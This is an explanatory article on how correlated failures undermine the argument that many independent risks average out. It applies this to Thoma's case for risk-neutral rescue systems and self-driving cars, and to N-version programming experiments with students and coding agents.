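# When AI systems fail together: correlated outcomes and the argument from many independent risks

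## How many risks can add up to a safe bet, and why independence matters

Spreading a risk over many separate cases usually makes the total result easier to predict. An insurer cannot tell which houses will burn down next year, but with enough houses it can estimate fairly well how many will. The same reasoning can apply to AI, because one company's software may face a similar risky choice in thousands of cars, hospitals or trading accounts. If good and bad luck even out across those cases, the company can look only at the average result and ignore the risk in each choice. But luck may not even out across copies of one system, because they can fail together.

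In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues over lunch. Each could call a coin toss, winning $200 if right and losing $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would accept if Samuelson promised him a hundred such bets.

The numbers seem to support him. He gains an average of $50 per toss, or $5,000 over a hundred tosses. He loses money half the time on a single toss, but over a hundred he loses money only if he wins 33 or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 attempts with a fair coin.

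The law of large numbers underlies this. Jacob Bernoulli proved its first version in a book published in 1713, after his death. As the number of independent trials grows, the share of successes becomes ever more likely to lie close to the chance of success in a single trial. Bernoulli also wanted to know how many trials are enough. *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers* (Seneta, 2013) reworks his example of repeated draws from a collection in which 30 of the 50 items are of the wanted kind. At least 6,491 draws are needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 that the share of wanted items drawn falls within 0.02 of the true 0.6.

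The colleague was risk-averse about one toss, giving up some expected value to avoid the spread of outcomes. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, and so would take even a single toss. According to the aggregation argument, someone who faces many similar gambles with favourable odds should take each of them, as a risk-neutral person would, because together they will almost certainly beat the safe choice. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) applies this argument to machines that decide on people's behalf, which Thoma calls moral proxies.

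Samuelson thought his colleague's reasoning was a fallacy. He proved that someone who maximises expected utility (the average of how much each outcome is worth to him, weighted by its probability) must refuse the hundred tosses if he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the sequence could bring him to. A hundred tosses make a loss less likely, but they raise the largest possible loss to $10,000. Whether expected value should decide such cases is a separate dispute. Both men were talking about independent tosses, and Samuelson's theorem explicitly covers only "independent ventures".

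### What correlation does to an average

Two outcomes are independent if learning one tells you nothing about the other. Pairwise correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly two outcomes vary together, from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (they always move together). If two machines each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 occasions. At ρ = 0.1 they fail together about 11 times in 10,000, and learning that one has failed raises the probability that the other has failed from 1% to about 11%. Such correlation usually comes from a common factor, such as a flaw in a model or a power cut, that affects many outcomes at once.

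The effect on an average takes one step of algebra. Suppose there are n outcomes, each with variance σ² (the average squared distance from its mean), and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains σ² once for each outcome, and ρσ² once for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1−ρ)/n + ρ]

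As n grows, (1−ρ)/n goes to zero. The other term does not contain n at all, so a variance of ρσ² remains however many cases there are. This is the risk floor. (The pairs need not all be equally correlated. If the outcomes have equal variances, the average correlation can stand in for ρ.)

Statisticians design around this formula. A random forest makes a prediction by averaging many noisy decision trees. *Random Forests*, a textbook chapter by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, explains that correlation between the trees limits how much averaging can help. The method therefore makes the trees less alike by letting each one choose from only a few randomly selected variables at every split. On a test of spam detection, its error rate was 4.88%, against 5.4% for averaged trees without the extra randomness.

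A more intuitive way to put the result is to ask how many independent cases would give an equally steady average. Setting σ²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

It can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred cases count as 9.2 and a million count as just under 10.

| Correlation ρ | 10 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 1,000,000 cases | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
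|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | just under 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A correlation of 0.001 is negligible for ten cases, but for a million it removes 99.9% of the apparent diversification, so small correlations matter most to the designers with the most copies in the field. Correlated draws could match the steadiness of Bernoulli's 6,491 independent draws only if ρ were below about 0.00015. Above that, no number of draws would be enough.

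If the correlation between any two of the hundred tosses were 0.1, Samuelson's colleague would still expect to gain $5,000, but on a normal approximation his chance of losing money would rise from one in 2,300 to about one in six. With a million such tosses, that chance would still be about one in seven.

The ceiling appears in practice. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula above, which Kohli takes from the statistician Kish, the nine count as 2.18 independent judges. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on the same kind of task and still found an effective number between 1.97 and 2.23. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information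 from Dependent Sources*, had already studied estimates with dependent errors and called the upper bounds on their combined precision "remarkably low".

### Many cases with one unknown success rate

In 1931, the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti found another way to see where the floor comes from. The statistician David Spiegelhalter explains his work in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*. A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if their order makes no difference to how probable you think the sequence is. Repeated trials of one program are often exchangeable. De Finetti proved that if you judge a sequence exchangeable, and it could go on forever, you should act as if the outcomes were independent, each with the same underlying chance of success, and you were unsure what that chance is.

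Suppose the colleague's coin comes from a box in which half the coins land his way 70% of the time and the other half only 30%, and he cannot tell which sort he has. A single toss is equivalent to the original bet, with an even chance of winning and an expected gain of $50. Over a million tosses, by the law of large numbers, his average result settles at a gain of about $110 a toss if he has the good coin and a loss of about $10 a toss if he has the bad one. His chance of ending up behind is about 39% after a hundred tosses and 50% after a million. Repetition averages out the luck of individual tosses, but it does not reduce the risk that he has the bad coin. For outcomes scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the risk floor ρσ² is the variance of the unknown success rate.

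However, the value of ρ alone does not determine how bad things can get. Suppose 100,000 machines each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and a tenth of that chance comes from a hidden flaw that has one chance in a thousand of stopping all of them at once. The correlation between any two machines is again about 0.1. But in 999 years out of 1,000 about 900 machines fail, slightly fewer than the expected 1,000, and in the remaining year all 100,000 do. A designer with ten years of records would probably see no sign of correlation, and could even say truthfully that next year will almost certainly turn out better than the expected value, despite the small chance that every machine fails.

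Samuelson's bettor had to commit to all hundred tosses in advance and could not use the early results to decide whether to stop. Someone free to stop could toss the coin from the box 20 times and identify it correctly about 97 times in 100. Dependence helps here, because when outcomes share a success rate, a small trial is informative about the rest, though it would not help much with the one-in-a-thousand flaw.

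### How much independence is enough

The law of large numbers does not need full independence. Seneta recounts how the Russian mathematician Pavel Nekrasov showed in 1902 that it is enough for each pair of outcomes to be independent, but wrongly treated this as necessary. His rival Andrei Markov published a counterexample in 1906, a sequence in which each outcome depends on the one before it. This was the first Markov chain. In 1913 Markov gave a more general condition, under which the average settles if the variance of the sum of n outcomes, divided by n², shrinks to zero as n grows. For outcomes with equal variances, this means that the average correlation across all pairs shrinks to zero.

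Suppose a company puts a hundred machines in each of many towns. Machines in the same town share a power supply, which correlates their failures at 0.5, but failures in different towns are independent. Each town's hundred machines then count as about two independent machines. A hundred towns count as 198 and a thousand towns as 1,980, and the number grows without limit as towns are added. If every machine also runs software with the same flaw, the average correlation stops falling at some level above zero, which limits how many independent machines the total can count as.

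So it matters where the dependence comes from. For AI systems there are at least four sources.

AI systems can fail together because they share a model. If a thousand products call the same model, they all share its flaws. Buying from different suppliers helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 language-model judges to check product labels for online shops, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34, nearly two-thirds as much, between judges from different families.

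Shared training may account for some of the remainder, since separately built models can learn from much the same material. Random forests are an example. For a fixed training set, the trees are uncorrelated because each gets its own random draws. They become correlated once you consider that the training set could have been different, because they all share the quirks of the one sample they learned from. A developer who only looks at systems trained on one dataset can therefore find them independent even though they are all exposed to the same flaws in the data.

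Systems that share nothing internally can still fail together when they face the same conditions, such as a storm, a network failure or a batch of unusually hard cases. Kohli tried to estimate how much hard cases mattered. The panel of nine was 22 percentage points less accurate than nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been, and the difficulty of the items explained only 6.8% of that gap (13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty). This suggests that the models share flaws. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, so an item that is easy for people and hard for every language model would count as a shared flaw.

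The last source of correlation is copying, where one system's output influences another's. The pattern of influence matters as much as its strength. If each system in a line of a million copies the one just before it half the time and decides independently the rest of the time, the influence fades along the line, much as in Markov's chains, and the million count as about 333,000 independent systems. If each instead copies a single leader half the time, any two followers have a correlation of 0.25, and the million count as about four.

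### Identical choices and correlated outcomes

Every copy of a system can make the same choice without their outcomes being highly correlated. Thoma's version of the aggregation argument has separate assumptions that the designer makes the same choice every time and that the outcomes are independent, and either can hold without the other. Two cars running the same software can meet unrelated hazards, such as a child running after a ball in one street and a patch of ice in another town. The software applies the same rule in both places, but whether anyone gets hurt depends mostly on local conditions. Two cars from rival companies, with quite different software, may still both stop in the road when the mobile network goes down.

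The aggregation argument depends on whether local or shared factors decide the outcomes. Suppose the software accepts a manoeuvre because it estimates the chance of a crash at one in a thousand. If the estimate is right, and the remaining uncertainty is about what happens in each street, then the crashes are close to independent and the argument works well. Now suppose the software misjudges wet roads, where the true chance is one in a hundred. The crashes still happen in different streets for different immediate reasons, and none causes another. But every car uses the same wrong estimate, so the fleet's average crash rate on wet roads approaches one in a hundred, and does so more reliably as the fleet grows.

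## Rescue centres and self-driving cars: the argument for risk-neutral machines, recalculated

Samuelson's colleague was betting his own money, but a self-driving car takes risks on someone else's behalf. It is not clear whether it acts for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the company or regulator that decides how thousands of such cars behave. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. She distinguishes low-level agents, who are the users a machine serves and the people it replaces, from high-level agents, who are the designers and regulators who set the behaviour of many machines at once. Thoma argues that the two groups can reasonably want different machines whenever a choice involves risk, because caution that looks sensible in one case can look unreasonable across thousands of cases.

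Current practice already favours one side. Designers usually write an objective function, which scores outcomes by how well they meet the machine's goals, and then program or train the machine to get the highest expected score. Such a machine is risk-neutral about the score. It can still be cautious about money. If the value of a sum is its square root, for instance, a certain £100 is worth 10, while a 50% chance of £300 is worth only 8.66 on average, as Thoma worked out in a seminar talk. But this works only because each extra pound is worth less than the one before. If every life counts equally, a machine of the standard kind cannot be cautious about lives in this way. People often are, and Thoma calls their attitude "pure" risk aversion. (Language models seem to be moving away from it. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that the newest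 ones tend to choose more risk-neutrally than older ones, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as an exception.)

### One choice at a time

Thoma's first case is an automated rescue centre that has one team to send and two accidents to choose between. At Accident 1 the team will certainly save one person. At Accident 2 it has an equal chance of saving three people or nobody. A risk-neutral centre sends the team to Accident 2, where the expected number of lives saved is 1.5. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1 even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three people at Accident 2 to 34%. The expected number is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral centre must still choose Accident 2.

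This is Samuelson's bet with lives in place of money. Going to Accident 2 has an even chance of saving two more people than the certain rescue or one fewer.

In the second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches someone stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two passengers comes up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. Staying means 0.003 expected deaths and changing means 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Staying is three times as likely to kill someone, but Thoma expects many people to stay because it is "safe" in the sense that it rules out killing two.

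If machines act for low-level agents, they should sometimes be able to make these cautious choices. Users could set their car's attitude to risk, or designers could copy the attitude that most people report on reflection. A designer who does not know the user's attitude could adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable, a principle Thoma takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak.

### The same choices in bulk

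Hardly any human coordinator faces the rescue choice twice, and no government can dictate what drivers do in a split-second emergency. So nobody controlled large numbers of these choices before machines made them, but the designer of a rescue system or a self-driving car does. Thoma therefore asks what a high-level agent should do when it must choose a single option for a hundred rescues at once, or for 100,000 lane choices.

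Always going to Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people. Always going to Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance that it saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. The chance is about 0.04%, or one in 2,300, because fewer than 100 are saved only if the gamble succeeds 33 times or fewer. Samuelson's colleague faced the same odds on his hundred tosses.

Always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, and always changing lanes kills 200. Thoma puts the chance that staying kills fewer than 250 people at under 0.1%, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 at about 0.7%. An exact calculation gives about 0.14% for the first figure, which doesn't affect her argument. If both sets of outcomes are independent, changing lanes kills more people than staying in only about 1 in 10,000 trials.

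By the aggregation argument, the high-level agent therefore seems required to be risk-neutral, because the risky policy is almost certainly better in total. Thoma notes that the same would be true of a low-level agent who faced the choice often enough, but in her two cases any one driver or coordinator faces it rarely, and the stakes are high.

Someone very risk-averse could reply that "almost certainly better" is not enough, because risk aversion means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when they are improbable. Zhao raises this objection in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* and answers it with a theorem about expected utility. As independent gambles with positive expected value accumulate, the average total grows in proportion to their number, but for identical gambles the typical deviation from it grows only with the square root of that number. With enough gambles, everyone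 prefers the whole series to doing nothing, except people whose dislike of losses grows exponentially or faster with the size of the loss. Someone who would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth, as in Samuelson's theorem, is one of these exceptions. The gambles need not be identical, but no single one may be so large that it outweighs the rest.

Suppose a designer values a total number of lives saved by its square root. For one rescue, the gamble is worth 0.87 on average and the certain rescue is worth 1, so the designer chooses the certain rescue. For a hundred independent rescues, gambling every time is worth about 12.2 on average and choosing the certain rescue every time is worth 10, so the same designer gambles every time.

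### What each perspective costs

Thoma does not conclude that high-level agents should always decide. But if machines defer to low-level agents, designers have to knowingly build a fleet that will almost certainly kill more people than another they could have built, and regulators must not step in. She thinks designers would find it hard to ignore the total number of deaths, since it is the consequence of their decision.

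If high-level agents decide instead, machines will make choices that many people would reject even after careful thought. Companies or governments will also take over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. Reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and one traditional liberal answer is to let each person decide. The owner of a risk-neutral car may also have to live with the memory of a crash that resulted from a choice they would never have made.

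Sharing the responsibility doesn't solve the problem either. It seems unfair to blame a company for the extra deaths caused by a fleet that copied its owners' caution, and equally unfair to blame a user when a risk-neutral machine saves nobody although it could have saved one person for certain. Thoma also cites an argument from luck for placing responsibility higher up. Two people can use identical cars in the same way, and only one of the cars may ever meet a stumbling pedestrian.

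In a shorter public version of the argument, Thoma says that the right answer may vary with context. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, similarly distinguish proxy agents, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers set or tightly limit. They also list compromises, such as a menu of machines with different fixed attitudes. A menu gives users some say, but if most users pick the cautious machine, the total outcome will still almost certainly be worse.

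### Where independence comes in

All of these drawbacks depend on the bulk figures, and those figures depend on the separate choices having independent outcomes and probabilities. Thoma states this assumption when she describes both bulk cases, and repeats it when she returns to the question of whom machines should act for.

Thoma assumes independence to isolate one philosophical problem, and she does not claim that real fleets satisfy this assumption. If one car's behaviour changed the risks that other cars faced, owners might all agree to a common setting for their own benefit, for example to prevent traffic jams. The two perspectives would then recommend much the same thing. When the choices are independent, the two perspectives differ only in their attitudes to risk.

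However, a person faces the bulk choice because one design governs many machines, and a shared design is an obvious source of correlated outcomes. Thoma also restricts herself to machines that can put a precise probability on each outcome, but this does not rule out correlation. Each rescue can have exactly a 50% chance of success even if a hundred of them succeed or fail together.

Zhao gives the extreme case in a footnote. If one coin toss settles all hundred of Samuelson's bets, the bettor wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and anyone who would refuse a single bet would refuse this too. In the rescue case, the team would save 300 people or nobody. The designer who values lives by their square root scores this gamble at 8.7 and the certain rescues at 10, and so goes back to choosing them.

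*Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) considers the same choice between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, faced by a vast number of similar decision-makers whose results may depend on one another. Wilkinson argues that a version of the law of large numbers still applies if the correlation between two outcomes fades to zero as the decision-makers get further apart in space and time. This condition is more plausible for unconnected strangers than for a fleet of self-driving cars, because cars that run the same software have the same bugs however far apart they are.

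### A hundred rescues at a correlation of 0.1

Thoma does not calculate what happens if the outcomes are not independent. The recalculations from here on are this reference's own. Each rescue still has a 50% chance of success, so the gambling policy still saves 150 people on average, but the correlation between any two rescues is now 0.1.

That correlation could arise in many ways. Suppose, for example, that the rescues at Accident 2 all rely on a new type of boat. There is a 10% chance that their success depends entirely on whether the boat can cope with rough water, in which case all hundred rescues are equally likely to succeed together or fail together. The other 90% of the time, the rescues are independent. The gambling policy then does worse than the safe one about 5% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases it saves nobody.

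In another version, the boat's success rate is unknown and could be anywhere between 0 and 100%, with values near 50% the most likely. (The calculation uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown proportions, with both parameters set at 4.5.) The gambling policy now does worse about 17% of the time, more than three times as often as in the first version, but the losses are much milder. In about half of the bad cases it still saves more than 80 people, and the chance that it saves nobody is about one in 380,000.

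A third version has a boat that succeeds either 34% of the time or 66% of the time, with equal probability.

| How the rescues are linked | Gambling saves fewer than the safe policy: 100 rescues | The same, as the number of rescues grows without limit | Gambling saves fewer than 50 people in 100 rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.04% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| 10% chance that one toss decides all | 5% | 5% | 5% |
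| Success rate varies smoothly | 17% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Success rate is 34% or 66% | 22% | 0% | under 0.01% |

The last three rows have the same expected number of lives saved, the same correlation and the same standard deviation (the square root of the variance). That standard deviation is about 50 lives, compared with 15 if the rescues were independent. All three rows count as about nine independent rescues under the formula for the effective number. But one has a 5% chance of total failure, another loses by a small margin about one time in six, and the third loses more often than the other two over a hundred rescues, though almost never over a million.

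The reason is that gambling breaks even with the safe policy at a success rate of one third. Over many rescues, the comparison depends on how likely the success rate is to fall below one third, and by how much. In the third version, even the bad boat succeeds slightly more than a third of the time, so the aggregation argument eventually works, despite a correlation that would normally seem to defeat it.

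Correlation leaves the expected values unchanged, so it gives someone who was already risk-neutral no reason to reconsider. It does weaken the case for persuading everyone else, though the effect can be modest. In the first version, the square-root designer still values the hundred gambles at about 11.9, well above 10. A more cautious designer might well refuse them because of the 5% chance of saving nobody.

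### A flaw in every car

A correlation of 0.1 is quite large, but the lane case shows how much damage even a far smaller correlation can do if it comes from a rare shared flaw.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cars' software misjudges the speed of traffic coming up from behind. With the flaw, changing lanes causes a fatal crash 2% of the time. To keep the overall chance at Thoma's 0.1%, the crash rate without the flaw has to be about 0.081%. Each lane change is then as risky as before, and 100,000 of them still kill 200 people on average. But there is now a 99% chance of about 162 deaths and a 1% chance of about 4,000.

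| Always changing lanes, 100,000 times | Independent crashes | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of more than 250 deaths | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Average deaths when there are more than 250 | about 258 | about 4,000 |
| Chance of killing more people than always staying | about 0.01% | about 1% |
| Pairwise correlation | 0 | about 0.004 |
| Effective number of choices | 100,000 | about 270 |

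Changing lanes still leads to fewer deaths than staying 99% of the time, and usually by a wider margin than before, with 162 deaths instead of 200. The chance of more than 250 deaths, which is Thoma's measure, hardly changes. A designer who asked only whether the risky policy was almost certainly better would therefore get nearly the same answer in both columns. But the worst case has risen from slightly more than 250 deaths to thousands.

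The aggregation argument can still technically hold when outcomes are correlated, but it loses much of its appeal. "Almost certainly better" was persuasive in the original case partly because the unlucky outcomes were mild. Even at 258 deaths, the risky policy would have caused fewer deaths than the safe one causes on average. With the shared flaw, the unlucky outcome is more than 13 times as bad as that average.

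For a regulator, the relevant fleet may include cars from several companies, and those cars can share a flaw through their training data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that AI agents from different firms may converge on similar strategies without collaborating.

A shared flaw can also affect the cautious option, so it doesn't follow that the cars should stay in lane. If the same bug also makes staying in lane 20 times as dangerous as Thoma assumes, and the normal rate is again adjusted to keep her overall figure of 0.3%, always staying kills about 242 people without the flaw and 6,000 with it. Changing lanes is better in both situations, so even a designer who cared only about the worst case would choose it. If the flaw instead affected only how the software recognised pedestrians, the worst case would occur only under the policy of staying. The rescue case looks different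 because Thoma stipulates that the team will certainly save someone at Accident 1. A real centre that sends every team through the same dispatch software can't guarantee that.

Both recalculations also assume that the designer, like Samuelson's bettor, commits to the whole series in advance. A company that could stop partway would expect about 20 fatal crashes in the first 1,000 lane changes if the flaw were present, and about one if it were not. It could therefore withdraw the manoeuvre after about 40 deaths instead of 4,000. Being able to stop would not help if the flaw stayed dormant until a rare condition, such as thick fog across a whole region, triggered it in many cars at once.

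## Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers dealt with shared flaws long before self-driving cars existed. They often install two or three copies of a vital part, such as a pump or a flight computer, so that the system keeps working if one fails. If each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail only once in a million attempts.

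Multiplying the probabilities of failure works only if the failures are independent. A flood can stop two pumps at once, and so can a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, or a common-mode failure if the parts also fail in the same way. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

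The beta-factor model is a simple way to quantify the problem. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures affects all the units at once, and that the rest are independent. Suppose β is 5% for the two pumps. In a million attempts, a shared cause stops both about 50 times and coincidence stops both about 0.9 times, so the pair fails about 51 times, compared with once if all failures were independent. A third pump would lower that only to about 50, and further pumps would hardly change it. The engineer has to reduce the shared failures, perhaps by putting the pumps in separate rooms or buying them from different makers.

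For rare failures, β nearly equals the pairwise correlation ρ. The earlier example of 100,000 machines with a hidden flaw was a beta-factor model with β = 10%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Pumps wear out at different times, but software does not wear out. As Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), a program fails when an input reaches a mistake in its design, and an identical copy fails on the same input. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore each write a program to the same specification, and the system takes the majority answer. Supporters hoped the teams would make different mistakes, and some reliability calculations treated the programs' failures as independent.

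Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

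The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the inputs right. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the failures were independent, this would have happened only 127 times, and three or more programs would have failed together less than once. Three or more failed together 704 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

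Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for only one of the two possible angles (0° and 180°). This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had debugged using an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that compilers and tests catch individual slips but miss shared misconceptions.

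Voting still reduced failures on average. The average program failed 702 times in the million tests. The published counts imply that the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 37 times. If the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed about once. Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

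### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics mainly objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming done properly. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method, and that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. The 200 tests only checked whether programs could enter the experiment, and the students had already tested their programs before that. Every university experiment had used students, and in Knight and Leveson's, a program by someone with more than ten years of professional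 experience had faults whose failures correlated with those in a program by a student with none.

The critics also cited a later experiment of their own, with six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the published papers contained no test for this. They also complained that the 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

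Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised a stronger objection. He argued that voting gives a wrong answer only if the failing programs make similar errors, because otherwise no majority forms. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed. How much a missing answer matters depends on what the machine can safely do without one. Their 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals that turn red when two programs disagree. A train can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight often has no equivalent safe option.

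*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* soon reported a further test of independence, by a NASA-led team that included John Kelly, another of the critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the team ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

### Why separate work is not enough

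Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen even if the programmers never communicate. Imagine everyone who might write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of them whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

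Chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the programs failed independently, the chance of two failing together would be only the square of the average failure probability. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose nine inputs in ten are easy and no program fails on them, while one in ten is hard and 10% of programs fail on it. A randomly chosen program then fails on 1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail on one input in 10,000. Instead they both fail on ten in 10,000, because both fail on a hard input with probability 1%. If one program fails, the input must be hard, so the other's chance of failure rises from 1% to 10%. This is much like drawing a coin from the mixed box, except that a new coin is drawn for each input.

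When some inputs are harder than others, a reliable majority vote can need many more programs. Eckhardt and Lee took a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but with the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes 17. If more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on some input, adding programs makes a wrong majority on that input more likely.

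Nobody can measure θ for a new project without commissioning many programs, so Littlewood and colleagues warn against arguing that two programs that each fail once in 1,000 runs will both fail on the same run only once in a million. Establishing that rate requires testing the pair, and by their formula it takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to be 99% confident that the pair fails at most once in a million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems require.

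### Choosing methods that make different mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different languages or testing regimes. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance gives way to a covariance:

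Chance that both fail = (average of θ for method A) × (average of θ for method B) + covariance of the two

A covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example above, let each method have its own hard tenth of the inputs, and vary how much the two tenths overlap:

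| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail, per 10,000 inputs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1 (as if independent) | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.01 |

So a method can be worth adding even if it is no better than the existing one, as long as it fails in different cases. It is hard to know in advance which methods will do so. Using a different programming language, for example, does not prevent a mistake about geometry.

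Industry has disagreed about whether writing programs separately is worth the effort. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used deliberately varied software for the A320's flight controls. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations catch errors in the requirements, which would otherwise carry over into every program.

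### Language models as the programmers

Writing several programs used to cost several times as much as writing one, but AI coding agents have made it cheap. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment with its original specification in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the attempts passed the 200 entry tests.

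| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | less than 1 |

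The agents' programs were better individually than the students', but voting cut their failures only by a factor of three, compared with 19 for the students' programs. The main reason is that many of the agents' programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared across languages and across agents from different companies. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs had faults, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

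Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that N-version programming with agents is a useful engineering strategy, because 68% of the groups of three never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. That is fair, but the drop in average failures, from 387 per single program to 131 per group, overstates the method's benefit. One program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average single program failed only about 173 times. Much of the benefit of voting was therefore protection against that one program. The experiment also covers only one specification, with one attempt per combination.

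Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They compared the improvement from voting among programs with the improvement that would be possible if the programs failed independently. With five programs, voting achieved 44% of that possible improvement, raising reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. When all five came from the same model, it achieved 24%.

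They also found that mixing models helped most, mixing languages helped somewhat, and changing the prompt did almost nothing. The least correlated pair of models achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. But even the most reliable pair, at 0.97, did not beat the best single model, at 0.98, because adding a weaker model brings in more mistakes as well as different ones.

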